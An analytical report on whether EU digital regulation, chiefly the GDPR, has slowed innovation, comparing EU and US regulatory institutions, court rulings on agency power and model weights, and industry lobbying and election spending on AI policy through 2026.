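Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in exchange for shares, can stop investing as soon as a new law worries them. The best-known study of the GDPR's economic effects, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, used records of venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals for EU technology start-ups fell by 26.1 per cent relative to American ones after the law took effect. The fall was about 31 per cent for start-ups that relied heavily on data, and 30 per cent for companies no more than three years old. The fall was largest in the first six months.

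Foreign investors retreated furthest, as Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, reported:

| Investor's home | Fall in number of deals, relative to the US | Fall in money per deal, relative to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22.2% | 41.9% |
| Another EU country | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| Same country as the start-up | 12.1% | 28.1% |

They suggest that local investors have a better idea of what compliance will cost and how strictly the regulator will enforce the law.

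The meaning of the 26 per cent figure has changed as people have repeated it. In the 2021 study, it referred to the number of deals, counted up to April 2019. *The Constitution of Innovation* (Garicano, Holmström and Petit, 2025) cites that study but presents the figure as a fall in venture investment. ITIF then cites *The Constitution of Innovation* for the claim that venture investment in European technology has fallen by 26 per cent relative to the United States since the GDPR, which makes it a claim about money invested up to the present.

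An earlier figure was even less reliable. ITIF (2018) said that venture capital for EU technology firms had fallen by more than 50 per cent. It relied on the first version of the same research, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), which covered only the first four months of the new law. That version found 17.6 per cent fewer deals and 39.6 per cent less money per deal, which together imply a fall of about 50 per cent. But when the economists directly estimated the total invested, one of their methods gave a fall of 26.5 per cent.

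### How the comparison works, and how it can mislead

European investment could have fallen in 2018 for reasons that had nothing to do with privacy. Jia and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison, which sets the change in a group that the law affected against the change in a group that it did not. In simplified form:

effect = (EU deals after ÷ EU deals before) ÷ (US deals after ÷ US deals before) − 1

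Suppose that the EU and the United States each had 100 deals a month before the GDPR, and that afterwards the EU had 85 and the United States 115 (the figures are invented). European deals fell by 15 per cent, but the estimated effect is a fall of 26.1 per cent, because 0.85 ÷ 1.15 is about 0.739. The method assumes that, without the law, European deals would have grown at the same rate as American ones. The estimate would be almost the same if European deals had stayed at 100 while American deals rose to 135, so a study can report a "relative fall" even when the number of European deals has not fallen. The studies themselves use regressions that also adjust for lasting differences between countries and for local economic conditions.

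The comparison would be misleading if the two groups were already drifting apart, but Jia and colleagues found no significant divergence before the spring of 2018. It would also be misleading if something else affected only one group at about the same time. The United States, for example, cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent in January 2018, which may have encouraged investment there. But the published study found a similar fall when it compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States, so American tax policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

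The law may also have affected the comparison group, which is a harder problem. Suppose both sides would have stayed at 100 deals without the GDPR, but the law led investors to move ten of them from Europe to America. The EU then has 90 and the United States 110, so the formula gives a fall of 18 per cent, although Europe lost only 10 per cent. The economists acknowledge this possibility. They also compare privacy law to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country can attract investors with lax rules even if all countries would be better off with strict ones.

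*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) is a more careful study, but it is not the source of ITIF's figure. It uses deals from 2014 to 2019 and adds a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that do not. A general American boom would lift both kinds of industry, so it cancels out. In data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU ones fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the comparison groups. This result covers only those rounds, not all investment, and money that moved across the Atlantic can still exaggerate it.

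The GDPR therefore probably reduced the number of investment deals, especially for young companies and those with foreign backers. Nobody has shown that the effect lasted beyond 2019. Fewer deals are not purely a loss, because some of the start-ups that missed out may have had business models the law was meant to discourage.

### Apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, claim a larger effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent.

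The researchers think the missing new apps matter more than the withdrawn old ones. Developers know when few people use an old app, but they cannot easily predict which new apps will succeed. If they could, higher costs would deter only the failures. But the number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests that the missing apps included many that people would have liked. The study's economic model puts the long-run loss to consumers at 32 per cent of the value they get from apps, but it assumes that the GDPR caused the fall in new apps.

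The GDPR's effect on the number of apps is difficult to isolate. The law covers any app that handles EU residents' data, wherever its developer is, so the researchers could not find a good group of unaffected apps. They mostly compared the same store before and after the law applied. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that the disappearances could instead be explained by Google's first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store hardly changed that spring.

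This objection badly weakens the claim about apps that disappeared, but it weakens the claim about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. The decline began in both stores before the GDPR applied, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the app market was maturing. The study's survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app and then decided not to launch it.

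### Do the largest companies gain?

A law that raises everyone's costs can help the biggest companies if it hurts their rivals more. *Privacy and Market Concentration* tested this among the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. Websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent in the GDPR's first week, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent.

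Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results, so that large companies count for more. An invented example shows how it can rise while every company shrinks:

| | Sites using the large supplier | Sites using each of five small suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 500 | 100 | 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30 |
| After the law | 475 | 75 | 0.56² + 5 × 0.09² ≈ 0.35 |

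The sites have cut their use of suppliers by 15 per cent in total, and concentration has risen by about 17 per cent, as in the study. The large supplier has lost 25 customers, but its share has grown from 50 to 56 per cent. A website owner has reason to keep the large supplier, since a well-known firm with many lawyers looks like a smaller legal risk.

The increase in concentration came mainly from suppliers that use personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share. Overall concentration had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, but the increase persisted among advertising suppliers. The study's main weakness here is that it measures how many sites use a supplier, not how much the supplier earns, so it cannot show whether Google's profits rose.

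Compliance costs have lasted longer. In a 2025 review of the research, available from the law firm Clifford Chance, Francesco Decarolis and Cristiana Firullo describe spending on legal interpretation, documentation and monitoring as substantial and recurring. Because these costs recur, they discourage people from starting new companies as well as hurting those that existed in 2018.

Mert Demirer and colleagues studied the GDPR's effect on how much data companies use. They compared European customers of a large cloud-computing provider with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26 per cent less data and had reduced their computation by 15 per cent relative to the American ones, according to the newsletter Silicon Continent. This figure for data storage is unrelated to the 26 per cent for venture deals. The study is probably the source of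 Draghi's figure of a 20 per cent increase in the cost of data.

Some companies may have moved data to their own servers, which the provider's records would not show. It is also unclear how much of the fall was harmful. The GDPR tells companies to keep no more personal data than they need, so a retailer that deletes ten years of old customer records is doing what the law intended. But storage also falls when a hospital supplier abandons a useful product because it cannot work out what the law allows, and the records do not distinguish between the two cases.

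### Bradford's reply

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that strict digital laws are not the reason for Europe's lag. In an article for ProMarket, Bradford gives five other causes:

- **Fragmented markets.** Amazon began by selling English-language books to one huge country. A European bookseller would have faced many languages and sets of national rules.
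- **Capital markets.** European start-ups can often raise their first money at home but struggle in later rounds.
- **Bankruptcy law.** Failure costs European founders more, so they take fewer risks.
- **Immigration.** An immigrant founded or co-founded 55 per cent of America's billion-dollar start-ups.
- **Labour rules.** Where it is hard to dismiss staff, start-ups hire more cautiously. Several EU countries also enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a rival, and California does not.

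Bankruptcy, immigration and labour rules are regulation too. Bradford's argument therefore clears digital regulation of most of the blame, but not regulation in general.

Bradford's causes also do not account for the findings on venture capital. The venture capital studies use difference-in-differences comparisons, which remove any lasting difference between the two sides, so a bankruptcy law that was equally harsh in 2017 and 2019 cannot explain why deals fell between those years. For the same reason, these studies cannot explain why Europe was already behind in 2017, which Bradford's causes can. The two kinds of evidence are fairly compatible. Europe depends on American investors because it has little venture capital of its own, and foreign investors withdrew most.

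A rough calculation suggests that the GDPR explains less than half of the gap in venture investment between the EU and the United States. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. If the law cut European investment by 26 per cent, the EU's figure without it would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.74, or 0.27 per cent, closing about a seventh of the gap. If it cut investment by half, as ITIF said in 2018, the figure would have been 0.4 per cent, closing two-fifths. Both results are probably too high, because they assume that the early effect never faded and that the law applied for the whole decade.

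### Two reviews from 2026

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), published in July by the LSE's Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation, goes further than Bradford. It attributes only about 2 per cent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, and far more to industry structure, public research funding and fragmented capital markets.

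The 2 per cent figure is weak evidence about technology law because it comes from an OECD index of general product-market regulation, which was not designed to measure the burden of laws like the GDPR. The trend in research spending is more useful evidence. The gap widened steadily from 2005 to 2023 and did not widen faster when the GDPR arrived. If the law had been a main cause of the lag, one would expect some change in the trend.

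The paper also finds that after the GDPR, European patents in privacy technology grew by 23 per cent and American ones by 47 per cent. But what the paper calls high-quality patents grew faster in Europe, by 71 per cent compared with 44 per cent in America. It defines these as patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which measures international teamwork as much as quality. Patents in privacy technology are also unlikely to show damage from a privacy law, since the law increases demand for that technology. The companies most likely to suffer make apps or sell advertising, and many never apply for a patent.

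*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that regulation's effect on innovation depends on what a law regulates and how legislators design it. Rules that open a market to new companies, such as those that make banks share a customer's data at the customer's request, can encourage innovation. Rules that mainly add costs tend not to, and they think this happens more often in digital markets than in environmental ones. They note that the GDPR did not produce the thriving European privacy industry its supporters had hoped for. They still reject deregulation as a general solution, and advise suspicion when large incumbents want to scrap a rule that smaller companies want to keep. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, so that advice, at least, does not appear to favour its sponsors.

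However, Meyers and de Streel also write that the GDPR "has been deemed responsible" for Europe having less venture capital than the United States, citing the 2021 study by Jia, Jin and Wagman. That study measured a change after May 2018 and was not meant to explain the gap that already existed.

### Will AI rules have the same effect?

The existing evidence does not test whether AI regulation slows innovation. The Bay Area Council's *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, from a Californian business group, describes a study in which countries under the GDPR produced 10.8 per cent fewer AI patents than other countries, after allowing for earlier differences, but the GDPR is a privacy law. Tomić and Dragičević report that European AI patents grew faster than American ones around the time of the AI Act. However, they date the act to 2021, when the Commission proposed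 it, and have only one year of data from then on, during which no company had to comply with it.

The AI Act's effects may differ from the GDPR's because almost every business holds personal data, whereas the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on a few large developers. Its duties on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, are more like the GDPR because small companies also make these systems. Uncertainty may also deter investors again. Jia and colleagues thought that doubts about how regulators would enforce the GDPR had put some investors off, and the decision to postpone the high-risk duties has prolonged similar uncertainty for investors in AI.

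The postponement makes a good study possible. Researchers could compare European start-ups whose products will count as high-risk with other European AI start-ups, and make the same comparison in the United States. Their data should begin before April 2021, because investors may have reacted as soon as the Commission published its proposal that month. They should also sort American companies by whether they sell in Europe, since the act covers those that do.

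If the duties deter investors, funding for the high-risk group in Europe should have recovered somewhat after the delay became law in July 2026, and should fall again as December 2027 approaches. If neither happens, the claim that these duties damage investment will be hard to defend. Researchers should measure the amount invested as well as the number of deals, and continue for at least five years to establish whether any early shock lasts.

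This method will not work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them to produce reliable statistics. Researchers could instead record how many weeks after its American launch each new model reaches Europe, and which features it lacks when it arrives. They would still need the developers' internal documents to tell whether the AI Act, the GDPR or a shortage of chips caused a delay.

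## Which institutions explain the difference between the EU and the United States?

The EU has had general privacy legislation since 1995, and the United States still has none. Market size cannot explain the difference, because the United States had the larger digital market at the time and is home to most of the companies concerned. Bach and Newman attribute such differences to regulatory capacity. They tested their theory on two industries, one in which the United States had more influence and one in which the EU did.

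### Securities and personal data

Bach and Newman judge a regulator's expertise, coherence and power to punish by things an outsider can check, such as its budget, its staff's training, its age and the penalties it can legally impose.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, did well on all three. In the early 1980s, Swiss bank secrecy obstructed its two largest insider-trading cases. The SEC publicly considered excluding from American markets anyone who would not waive bank secrecy, and then offered foreign regulators information-sharing agreements. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading, and by 1998, 83 of 97 did.

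Between 1983 and 1991, American markets fell from almost five times the size of the main European markets to less than twice their size. European governments later built their own independent securities regulators and began to coordinate them. By about 2002 they were winning concessions from the US government, although the relative size of the markets had hardly changed since the late 1990s.

Europe led in regulating personal data despite its smaller market. In 2002 the United States had about 90,000 secure web servers and Europe had 28,000. But several European countries had set up data protection agencies in the 1970s, and the EU's 1995 directive let these agencies block data transfers to countries with inadequate rules. Nearly thirty countries adopted similar standards, including Canada and Japan, which had previously shared the American approach. In the United States, at least four federal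 bodies claimed some authority over privacy but barely coordinated.

*Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (Bach and Newman, 2008) found a similar contrast between medicines and cosmetics. The Food and Drug Administration set the world standard for medicines, and most foreign manufacturers feared it more than their own regulators. In cosmetics, where the American industry largely regulated itself, other countries copied the EU's lists of banned ingredients.

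The same Congress, courts and Constitution govern medicines, cosmetics, securities and privacy, so no general feature of American government can fully explain why the country has a strong drug regulator but no privacy regulator. Some of the explanation must be historical. Congress created the SEC after the crash of 1929 and strengthened drug regulation in 1938, after a medicine had killed more than 100 people. The Cambridge Analytica scandal led to a record fine for Facebook but no federal privacy law.

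The theory is based on a handful of industries, and its scores depend on judgement. In 2005 Bach and Newman thought it might be "just a matter of time" before the United States adopted comprehensive privacy rules, formally or informally. Congress has not passed such rules in the 21 years since. This does not refute their theory, because they tried to explain what states can achieve when they choose to act and had no general theory of what states want.

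### Making laws in Washington and Brussels

The US legislative process gives opponents of a bill many chances to stop it. A committee chair can refuse to schedule it, party leaders can keep it off the floor, either chamber can reject it, 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a vote on it, and the president can veto it. These veto points make it harder to pass new rules. They have less effect on monitoring and enforcement, although Congress can influence both because it sets the regulators' budgets.

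But EU law is not obviously easier to pass than US law. Most EU laws need a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. Together, the thirteen smallest countries could block a law, though they have less than a tenth of the EU's people. The number of veto points therefore doesn't explain much of the difference.

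The EU has two other advantages. With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose legislation, so Parliament and the governments argue over one text, whereas any member of Congress can introduce a rival bill. An EU regulation also automatically overrides conflicting national law, so that question is mostly settled before bargaining starts. In the United States, whether a federal law should override state law is one of the main things the parties bargain over, and two privacy bills failed partly because of that dispute.

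The Commission's monopoly on proposing laws helps the EU make rules only while the Commission wants them. If it loses interest, Parliament can ask for a proposal but cannot write its own. The Commission can also use its monopoly to propose weaker rules, as it has for training AI on personal data.

EU privacy law is harder to weaken than most other EU law because data protection is a treaty right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, legally binding since 2009, entitles everyone to the protection of their personal data and requires an independent authority to supervise it. The Court of Justice has enforced that right against the EU's own institutions. In 2015 it struck down Safe Harbor, the data-transfer agreement that Bach and Newman had described as settling the dispute between Europe and the United States, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement.

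The EU's treaty right to data protection supports both making and enforcing privacy rules. The American Constitution has no equivalent that people can use against companies, because its protection against unreasonable searches restrains only the government. European AI law has less support from such rights than privacy law does. The EU Charter protects people's data from AI companies but contains no specific right to safe AI models, which may be one reason the EU found it fairly easy to postpone parts of the AI Act.

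### What American agencies may do without Congress

When Congress doesn't act, a federal agency can try to apply an old statute to a new problem. The Supreme Court has made this much harder. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe two rulings that limit the making of rules:

- **West Virginia v. EPA (2022).** The environmental regulator had tried to shift electricity generation away from coal under a general clause of the Clean Air Act. The Court said that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political significance. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine.
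- **Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024).** For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. They must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although an agency's reasoning may still persuade them.

In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on Loper Bright to strike down net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. A general rule on AI models would face similar objections. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to make developers get approval before releasing a frontier model. The federal standards institute can only recommend standards, and the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to demand information from developers, exists to secure supplies for national defence.

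They are probably right about a general licensing rule. Yet within a year of their paper, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models under export-control law. These doctrines make it risky for an agency to publish a general rule, because anyone affected can challenge it. An order to a single company faces the same legal limits, but a judge can apply them only if the company sues. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill often don't sue, so the doctrines restrict published rules more than these less open orders.

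### Who can dismiss the regulators

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority read the Constitution as giving executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in a separate case decided the same day.

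The ruling gives presidents a powerful way to direct both rulemaking and enforcement. Its supporters can argue that this is more democratic, since voters elect the president but not trade commissioners. But it also makes enforcement less predictable, because a 20-year consent order spans five presidential elections, and the winner of each can replace the people who enforce it.

Congress could respond by taking powers away from the commission or by requiring a supermajority of commissioners to approve its decisions. The president would probably veto such a law. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that Congress might therefore need two-thirds of each chamber to take back powers it had granted on the understanding that the agency would be independent.

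European law does nearly the opposite for privacy regulators, protecting their independence. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. Not everyone who regulates technology in Europe has this independence. The commissioners who decide on fines under the Digital Markets Act are politicians who also have to consider trade relations with Washington.

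### Free speech and model weights

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how the United States can regulate privacy and AI. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling certain buyers data about doctors' prescriptions. The Court objected mainly that the state was trying to suppress marketing it disliked, and did not decide whether the data itself was speech. A general privacy law could survive that reasoning, but its drafters have to prepare for a challenge.

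For AI, the answer may depend on which part of the technology a law regulates. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects what models write, because people have a right to receive information whatever its source and developers make editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. On this view, a law dictating how a chatbot answers political questions would face a serious constitutional challenge.

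It is less clear whether publishing model weights, the billions of numbers that a developer releases with an open-weight model, counts as speech. If it does, the government will find it much harder to require a licence to publish them.

The argument that the First Amendment protects publishing model weights goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who needed the government's permission in the 1990s to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expressive. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that weights differ from source code because even a skilled engineer cannot read them and their main use is to make a computer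 do something.

Mark and Scher agree. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that the court in Bernstein's case refused to protect it. That overstates the ruling, because the Bernstein court expressed no opinion on whether object code could be expressive, as the Third Circuit noted in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). In 2001 another appeals court treated both source code and object code as speech when programmers use them to communicate with one another.

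In February 2026, in a case about computer files for 3D-printing guns, the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code and that whoever claims protection must show an expressive use. The court said judges should consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how and why they use the code, and what it communicates. Under this test, a researcher who publishes a model's weights so that colleagues can study how it works would have a better claim than a company that publishes them so that customers can run it.

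The law remains unsettled. The publisher of the gun files has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and an article in Lawfare argues that language models have "a clear claim" to be treated as pure speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. That seems sensible, since courts have long required licensing schemes for speech to have short deadlines and prompt judicial review, and an honest regulator could accept both. Mark and Scher also expect judges to be fairly lenient towards a rule based on a model's capabilities rather than the content of its output.

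### Overlapping and divided authority

The division of power between the federal government and the states has helped to block a national privacy law. In Bach and Newman's terms, it also reduces coherence, which should make the United States a weaker regulator. Yet states have won some of the largest privacy settlements in the world.

Overlapping authority in the United States probably explains the difference. A company that has satisfied the Federal Trade Commission may still face fifty state attorneys general, most of them elected, as well as private lawsuits. This is inefficient and sometimes unfair to the company, but it means that others can still act when one regulator does not. Coherence among regulators may matter more for negotiating with foreign governments than for enforcing the law at home.

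The EU's national privacy regulators mostly divide authority among themselves, so a slow lead regulator in Dublin can delay a case that affects people in 27 countries. This division limits monitoring and enforcement but not rulemaking. The EU avoids this problem when the Commission is the main enforcer, as with the Digital Markets Act, but enforcement then depends on one political body.

### Staff and budgets

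Most of these regulators are tiny compared with the companies they supervise. The American figures come from the FTC, including its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. The Irish and French figures are approximate.

| Regulator | Year | Staff | Budget | Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | 2022 | 1,119 | $376.5 million | Competition and consumer protection, including privacy |
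| Federal Trade Commission | 2025 | 1,225 | $425.7 million | Same |
| Federal Trade Commission | 2026 | 1,100 (requested) | $383.6 million | Same |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 2022 | About 200 | About €23 million | Data protection |
| France's CNIL | 2022 | About 270 | About €24 million | Data protection |

The US Federal Trade Commission looks much larger than Ireland's privacy regulator, but few of its staff work on privacy. In 2019 it told Congress that about 40 did, at a time when the Irish regulator had about 110 people. It also depends on the fees companies pay to notify it of mergers, which it expected to provide $301 million of its $383.6 million budget for 2026. It has asked for $426.7 million for 2027, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that it needed the increase to pay for expensive lawsuits and hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals.

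Regulators' budgets don't explain the results very well. The Federal Trade Commission has a smaller privacy staff than Ireland's regulator but has collected far more money in privacy cases. Alphabet's revenue in 2022 was about $283 billion, which equals the Irish regulator's annual budget roughly every 45 minutes. Small budgets limit monitoring most directly, and they also slow enforcement.

### Regulating other countries' companies

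Only one of the EU's seven gatekeepers, Booking, is European. A member of the European Parliament can therefore vote for strict platform rules without threatening many jobs at home, whereas a member of Congress from California cannot. This difference affects the willingness to make and enforce rules more than the ability.

Some European governments have been more lenient toward technology companies that benefit their own economies. Ireland depends on American technology companies for jobs and tax revenue, and other regulators have repeatedly pushed it to be tougher. In late 2023, when France and Germany had promising AI companies of their own, their governments tried to soften the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. However, national economic interest cannot explain why American states have been so tough on Meta, an American company.

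### TikTok

The United States has been much more willing to restrict a foreign company. In March 2024 members of the House introduced a bill that would force ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores. The House committee that had backed a general privacy bill in 2022 approved this one by 50 votes to 0. It became law 50 days after its introduction. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025, even assuming that it restricted speech.

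President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and extended that order several times. The sale closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline. Oracle and two investment firms each took 15 per cent of a new American company, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. Congress required the sale, but the president decided when the law would take effect and whether the deal satisfied it.

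The United States may have lacked either the capacity or the will to pass a privacy law. Under Bach and Newman's theory, a country can have capacity in one field and lack it in another. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States demanded data on airline passengers from Europe. It had little capacity in privacy but a great deal in border control, and could threaten airlines with the loss of landing rights and fines of $6,000 per passenger. The EU agreed to hand over some of the data. The TikTok law similarly relied on national security powers, and allowed fines on app stores of up to $5,000 per user.

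Compliance with the TikTok law is also easier to monitor than compliance with a general privacy law would be. Anyone can find out who owns a company and whether an app is in a store. Under a general privacy law, a regulator would have to check how thousands of companies use data inside their own systems. The sale therefore shows that Congress can get past its veto points when enough members want to, but not that the United States could enforce a law like the GDPR.

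Another part of the same legislative package is better evidence of a lack of will. It banned data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control, and made the Federal Trade Commission responsible for enforcement. Congress could have had the same agency restrict sales to American buyers, but brokers can still sell them much of the same data.

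Votes in Congress would help show whether the institution or disagreement among its members has held up privacy legislation. If majorities in both chambers voted for the same privacy bill and a minority of senators blocked it, the institution would be to blame. If the majority disappeared once the bill specified what would happen to state laws, the cause would be disagreement among members. Party leaders have kept the main privacy bills off the floor, so those votes haven't taken place.

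Researchers could test whether enforcement depends more on political will or on capacity by comparing how many privacy cases the Federal Trade Commission brings under successive presidents while its staff, budget and legal powers stay roughly the same. A sharp rise or fall would suggest that political will matters more. If a president who wanted more cases could not get them without more engineers or new powers, that would suggest that capacity is the limit.

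Over several decades, a country's willingness to regulate is harder to separate from its capacity to do so, because a country that doesn't want to regulate something has no reason to build a regulator for it. The Senate's version of the Privacy Act of 1974 would have created a federal privacy board, but Congress dropped the board from the final law. Even if Congress now passed a strong privacy law, it would probably take years to build an agency that could enforce it well.

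## Can companies and foreign governments weaken the rules?

Companies have helped stop one important AI bill and delay parts of the EU's AI Act, and fear of American retaliation reportedly held up a large European fine. Companies' spending and meetings are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they changed a decision. The AI industry spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026 but gained little.

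### Lobbying

The technology industry spends more on lobbying the EU than any other industry. Its 23 biggest lobbyists declare €73 million a year, 58 per cent more than in 2020, according to LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). Meta declares at least €10 million, the most of any company. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that declared spending across the whole digital industry rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns against corporate influence, worked on both counts, which use lobbyists' own declarations. It considers at least 16 of these implausibly high and suspects some large lobby groups of declaring too little.

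In the United States, 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 (Issue One, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology firm (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

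These sums are tiny for the companies. Meta took in $5.9 million about every 15 minutes in 2025. The totals don't show what the companies asked for. Anthropic, which has supported some safety laws, spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026 ($3.53 million compared with $2.22 million), according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

In 2025 company representatives accounted for 40 per cent of meetings with EU commissioners' political staff and business associations for another 29 per cent, according to figures from the news site Table.Media cited by LobbyControl. Non-governmental organisations had 16 per cent, down from 22 per cent under the previous Commission. The drop looks like a political choice, because officials had the same good reasons to meet the companies they regulate under the previous Commission.

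### Research on capture

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten influence over academics. The interviews are useful for deciding which methods to investigate, but they cannot measure how often those methods work.

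American agencies usually invite public comments before they make a rule, and some scholars fear that companies overwhelm the agencies with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI consultations, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenter. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

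This is evidence against the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. But the study measured what people sent to the agencies, not what the agencies did with it, and it could not cover private meetings. Tran and colleagues also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. An agency may cite a comment mainly to protect itself in court.

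### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best-known case of companies opposing an AI law and winning. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

Anthropic obtained changes before the final vote. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before its model had caused harm. The legislature then passed the bill by large majorities in August 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

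The AI Now Institute blames industry pressure for Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is nearly the opposite of the industry's complaint, since it would justify a broader law. But a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, which also concentrates on the largest models and requires much less of their developers, so it is hard to believe that SB 1047's narrow coverage was his main objection.

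He may have thought the first bill too burdensome, and companies may have persuaded him of that with good arguments or political pressure. Either way, their opposition delayed regulation by a year and removed the compulsory audits, but it did not stop California from regulating frontier developers.

### The 2026 midterm elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. By September, AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

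The two main networks want different things. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
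| South Carolina, Senate | Two pro-industry super PACs: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won |
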